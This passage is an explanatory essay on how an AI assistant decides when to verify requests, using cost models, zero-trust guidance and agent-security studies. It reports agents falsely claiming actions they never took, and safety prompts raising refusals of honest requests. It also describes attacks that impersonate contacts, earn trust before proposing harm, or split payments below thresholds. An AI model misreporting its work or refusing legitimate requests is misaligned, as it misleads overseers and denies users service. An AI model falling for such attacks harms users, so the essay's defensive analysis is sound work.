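Let p be the chance that a request is false, L the loss if the assistant carries out a false request, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly people's time. If the assistant acts without asking, the firm loses p × L on average. If it asks, the firm pays c every time but avoids the loss, provided the check always exposes a false request. The assistant should therefore ask when:

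p × L > c

With p at 0.5 percent and c at $5, the two sides are equal when L is $1,000. A $20 booking has an expected loss of ten cents, so it proceeds without a check, while a $40,000 payment has an expected loss of $200 and needs one. These numbers are illustrative, and p should differ by origin. If p is 5 percent, which might suit forwarded text, the threshold drops to $100.

Binary trust amounts to setting p to zero for everyone on the list. Then p × L is zero however large L is, so the assistant never asks, even when $40,000 is at stake.

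Suppose that in one year the assistant receives 1,000 requests for $20 bookings and ten for $40,000 payments, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being false:

| Policy | Cost of asking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Always ask | $5,050 | $0 | $5,050 |
| Ask above $1,000 | $50 | $100 | $150 |

Asking about everything costs more than the fraud it prevents.

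L has to include everything the action makes possible. Changing a supplier's record moves no money, but every later payment goes to the new account until someone notices. L excludes anything the firm can recover, so it is low for a booking that Mara can cancel. L is hard to estimate for a leaked customer list, which nobody can recall.

Researchers have used similar reasoning for an agent's ordinary mistakes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Weitekamp and colleagues, 2025) models when to interrupt the user during a long task. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5 percent less time with these interruptions than when users could check only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the interruptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for an answer or ask a person. In that model, the best policy is to search longer before asking as questions become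 more burdensome. Neither model includes an attacker trying to avoid the question.

### Why a phone call is better evidence than a reply

If the assistant doubts Tom's request, it could email him to ask whether he sent it. Let t be the chance that a true request gets a yes, and f the chance that a false one does. After a yes, the chance that the request is false becomes:

p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × t)

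If a thief controls the mailbox, the thief will say yes as readily as Tom would. Then f equals t, the two cancel out, and the result is p again. More messages from the same mailbox don't change it.

Out-of-band confirmation works because it makes f smaller than t. Suppose Tom always confirms a genuine request by phone, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of also controlling his number. A yes then lowers p from 0.5 percent to about 0.025 percent, which raises the threshold from $1,000 to about $20,000. A $40,000 payment would therefore justify a second check, as long as it didn't depend on the same phone.

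The call has to reach someone who would know whether the note is genuine. If a forged note fooled Tom, f is close to 1 for him, and only a call to the supplier helps.

Familiar details in a message are also weak evidence that it is genuine. *ContextLure* (2026) describes an attacker who silently reads a user's earlier conversations with an agent, then cites a real detail from them to make an unauthorised request look like part of the same business. An attacker who has read Tom's email can likewise mention last month's order as easily as Tom can.

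### Comparison with zero trust

Security engineers already grade access to computer systems in a similar way. Companies used to rely on a guarded perimeter, and anyone who got inside could reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. Under zero trust, the system instead evaluates each request for access, grants only what the task needs, and doesn't treat permission for one resource as permission for another.

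Rose and colleagues describe two ways to make the decision. A system can require a request to meet every item on a list of criteria, much like Mara's table. Or it can combine the evidence into a score and compare it with a threshold for that resource, which is closer to comparing p × L with c. They say the system should ideally consider past behaviour too. For example, if someone in personnel normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, the system might send an alert when they open more than 100.

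Zero trust is not enough for Mara because it evaluates the account, device and circumstances of a request, but not who wrote the text inside it. When Tom forwards the forged note, the account is his, the laptop is in good order and the time of day is normal. The separate column for forwarded text covers this case.

Zero trust is practical for ordinary systems. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 examples of it using commercial technology. But in 2020, Rose and colleagues knew of no rigorous study of how people behave under zero trust, and they warned that constant security demands could wear users down.

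### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always invent circumstances in which a forbidden action would be proper, and that a rule strict enough to stop this will also block honest requests. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In Mara's case, the same email could come from a supplier that has changed banks or from a fraudster.

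The agent sees the same thing in both situations, so it acts on what it sees with the same probability, π, in both. It carries out the attack with probability π and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − π. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The proof is correct, but it concerns error rates, and one error may cost far more than the other. Suppose 5 percent of such notes are forged, acting on a forgery costs $40,000, and wrongly blocking a supplier costs $50 in delay and annoyance. Mara can't avoid both errors, but always blocking would cost her an average of $47.50 per note, compared with $2,000 for always acting.

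She can also check by calling the supplier's old number. The supplier should say yes in one situation and no in the other, so the proof would no longer apply to that pair, because it requires the two situations to remain indistinguishable after any verification. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that further verification can remove the ambiguity.

The problem returns if the attacker also controls the phone or has an accomplice at the supplier. Some claims are also hard to check, such as a warning that an important client will leave unless someone replies today. Verification therefore reduces but doesn't eliminate the cases in which the agent has to guess, and each check has a cost of c.

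### What agents do when they can check

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents verify requests when no rule requires them to. They gave agents simulated apps for payments, messages and other daily business, and had GPT-5.4 impersonate the user's family, colleagues and other contacts. An attack succeeded if the agent sent money or gave away sensitive information. On 160 tasks in Chinese, success rates ranged from 16.9 percent against GPT-6 to 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

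In half the tasks, the agent could check the attacker's story, for example by calling a relative who would deny it. In a quarter, nobody was reachable, and in the rest, accomplices answered and backed up the attacker. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no honest source to check with. The attackers in those harder tasks also knew more about the user and made more requests, so the lack of an honest source may not explain the whole increase. When accomplices confirmed the story, some agents went ahead more confidently than before.

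On average, the 11 models verified only 14.5 percent of the points that the researchers had marked for checking. They also reported actions they hadn't taken, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false reports across the 160 tasks. Mara's firm should therefore have software record each confirmation, rather than rely on the assistant's report that it called the supplier.

He and colleagues also measured how caution affects honest requests. A safety prompt cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 percent, but raised the model's refusals of honest requests from 45 to 55 percent. They then trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for checking. It refused only 5 percent of honest requests and completed 77.5 percent of them after verification. The training helped the small model a great deal, but attacks still succeeded against it 38.8 percent of the time.

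### Approval fatigue

The rule for asking depends on someone examining each question properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many actions in a row stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness.

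Stronger evidence comes from an experiment the company commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. However, the company was making the case for that reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than Mara would because they weren't working on their own projects.

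If a check exposes only a fraction d of false requests, asking prevents an average loss of d × p × L, and the rule becomes:

d × p × L > c

The $1,000 threshold rises to about $7,400 when d is 13.6 percent and to $20,000 when d is 5 percent. Each needless question therefore does harm beyond its $5 cost, because it makes the useful questions less effective.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a policy similar to Mara's table, but without separate columns for origin. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved every action individually. Another decided only on the actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them. The third began by setting a separate rule of "allow", "ask" or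 "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions it had to decide on. The group that reviewed every action individually approved 40.3 percent. Overall, the people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions, although they answered fewer questions. They may have felt that their rules had already handled the danger. But Yan added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, since buying a $25 lounge pass isn't fraud.

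In a separate test in the same study, a language model sorted software tools into categories, and a "never" rule based on those categories missed 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped. Mara's table depends on similar sorting, since a tool called "update contact" might also change an account number.

People also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. The prompt "Update supplier record?" is nearly useless to Mara. She needs the old account number, the new one, the name of whoever supplied it and the phone number on the old contract.

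The assistant also should not conclude that Tom's requests have become safer because Mara keeps approving them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. If the assistant lowered p each time Mara approved a request, it would recreate the trust trap.

### Attackers who earn trust first

A patient attacker can also deliberately lower the assistant's estimate of p. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built websites that gave coding agents up to five pieces of correct help that the agents could verify, then proposed a harmful action the user hadn't requested. They tested the attack in 56 simulated business settings and counted it as successful if either of two attempts worked. Against Codex running on GPT-5.5, the success rate was 25.0 percent without prior help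 and 85.7 percent after five pieces. Against another agent, ZCode, it rose from 37.5 to 67.9 percent.

More help also meant a longer exchange, so trust may not explain the whole effect. A good record also wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers removed the site's references to official rules, the success rate against Codex fell to 12.5 percent, even after all five pieces of help.

Suppose Mara's assistant estimated p from Tom's record using Laplace's rule, so that p is 1/(n + 2) after n honest requests. With c at $5, the threshold for asking would be 5 × (n + 2) dollars. It would reach $510 after 100 requests for printer paper and about $5,000 after 1,000. Someone who stole Tom's account could immediately make requests up to that threshold without the assistant asking. A safer system would let a record of small orders lower p only for other small orders.

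Attackers can also stay below a threshold. He et al. describe attackers who began with a small fee of about 50 yuan and worked up to more than 3,000, while the agents judged each request on its own. Under Mara's $1,000 threshold, an attacker could take $40,500 in 45 payments of $900 without prompting a question. The assistant therefore has to apply the threshold to the total paid over a period, for each recipient and for each person making requests.

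### How well can anyone estimate p?

Mara cannot reliably measure p. She may never have seen a fraudulent request, and the detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested could barely distinguish a false claim of permission from a harmless sentence. The annual risk that someone steals Tom's account differs from p, because p also depends on the number of honest requests of the same kind.

Suppose one false request arrives every ten years. If Tom makes 1,000 ordinary requests a year, p for an ordinary request is about 0.01 percent. If he forwards two genuine changes of bank details a year and the false request is also a change of bank details, p for those requests is 0.1/2.1, or nearly 5 percent. A single trust score for Tom would not reflect this almost 500-fold difference.

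Attackers also adapt to the policy. If they learn that the assistant asks the user about amounts above $1,000, they will request $950, and p will rise for requests just below the threshold.

Many decisions don't need a precise estimate of p. With c at $5, the $40,000 payment needs a check if p is above 0.0125 percent, and the $20 booking can proceed without one if p is below 25 percent. An estimate of 0.5 percent could be almost 40 times too high or 50 times too low, and Mara would still get both decisions right. Precision matters for requests in between, such as a $1,500 order, which needs a check only if p is above about 0.33 percent.

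### A few fixed rules

In the example of the 1,010 requests, a fixed rule to call before any payment above $1,000 would have produced the same total of $150, so most of the saving didn't require grading people. Such a rule is easy to enforce and audit, and nobody can weaken it by earning trust through two years of helpful behavior.

Xu and colleagues tested a rule like this against their own attack. The agent could take a sensitive action only if the request came from the user or the firm's own rules, or the user had explicitly endorsed it. The action also had to be necessary to complete the task safely, and the firm's permission list had to allow it. No attack succeeded against either of the two agents tested, and both completed every task. With four other defences, which the researchers had rewritten as prompts, 0 to 21.4 percent of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 69.6 to 94.6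 percent of tasks.

The test favoured the rule, because every task had a safe route that avoided the sensitive action and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. The rule was also only an instruction in the prompt, which a model may fail to follow. Still, the result suggests that a fixed rule about origin helps against slow deception because the website's record of good advice doesn't affect whether it may authorise anything.

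Coding agents already combine fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's automatic reviewer should never approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or do it themselves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same order of checks: block forbidden actions, allow harmless ones and send the rest to a person.

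Mara could set a rule that nothing in an email can make the assistant change bank details, send out passwords or edit its own policy. Genuine requests of these kinds are rare, a day's delay usually does little harm, and the damage from a fake one may be permanent. The impossibility argument still applies, since these rules will block some genuine requests, but she can handle those herself.

Grading is more useful for everyday requests such as bookings, drafts and copies of orders. If Mara trusted Tom completely for these, anyone who wrote to him could use the assistant. If she didn't trust him for any of them, she would have to approve every box of paper, and might then approve the $40,000 payment out of habit. A few classes of origin are enough to avoid both problems. Giving Tom a p of 0.4 percent and the junior clerk 0.6 percent would add work without making the firm safer, because nobody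 has enough evidence to distinguish them that finely.
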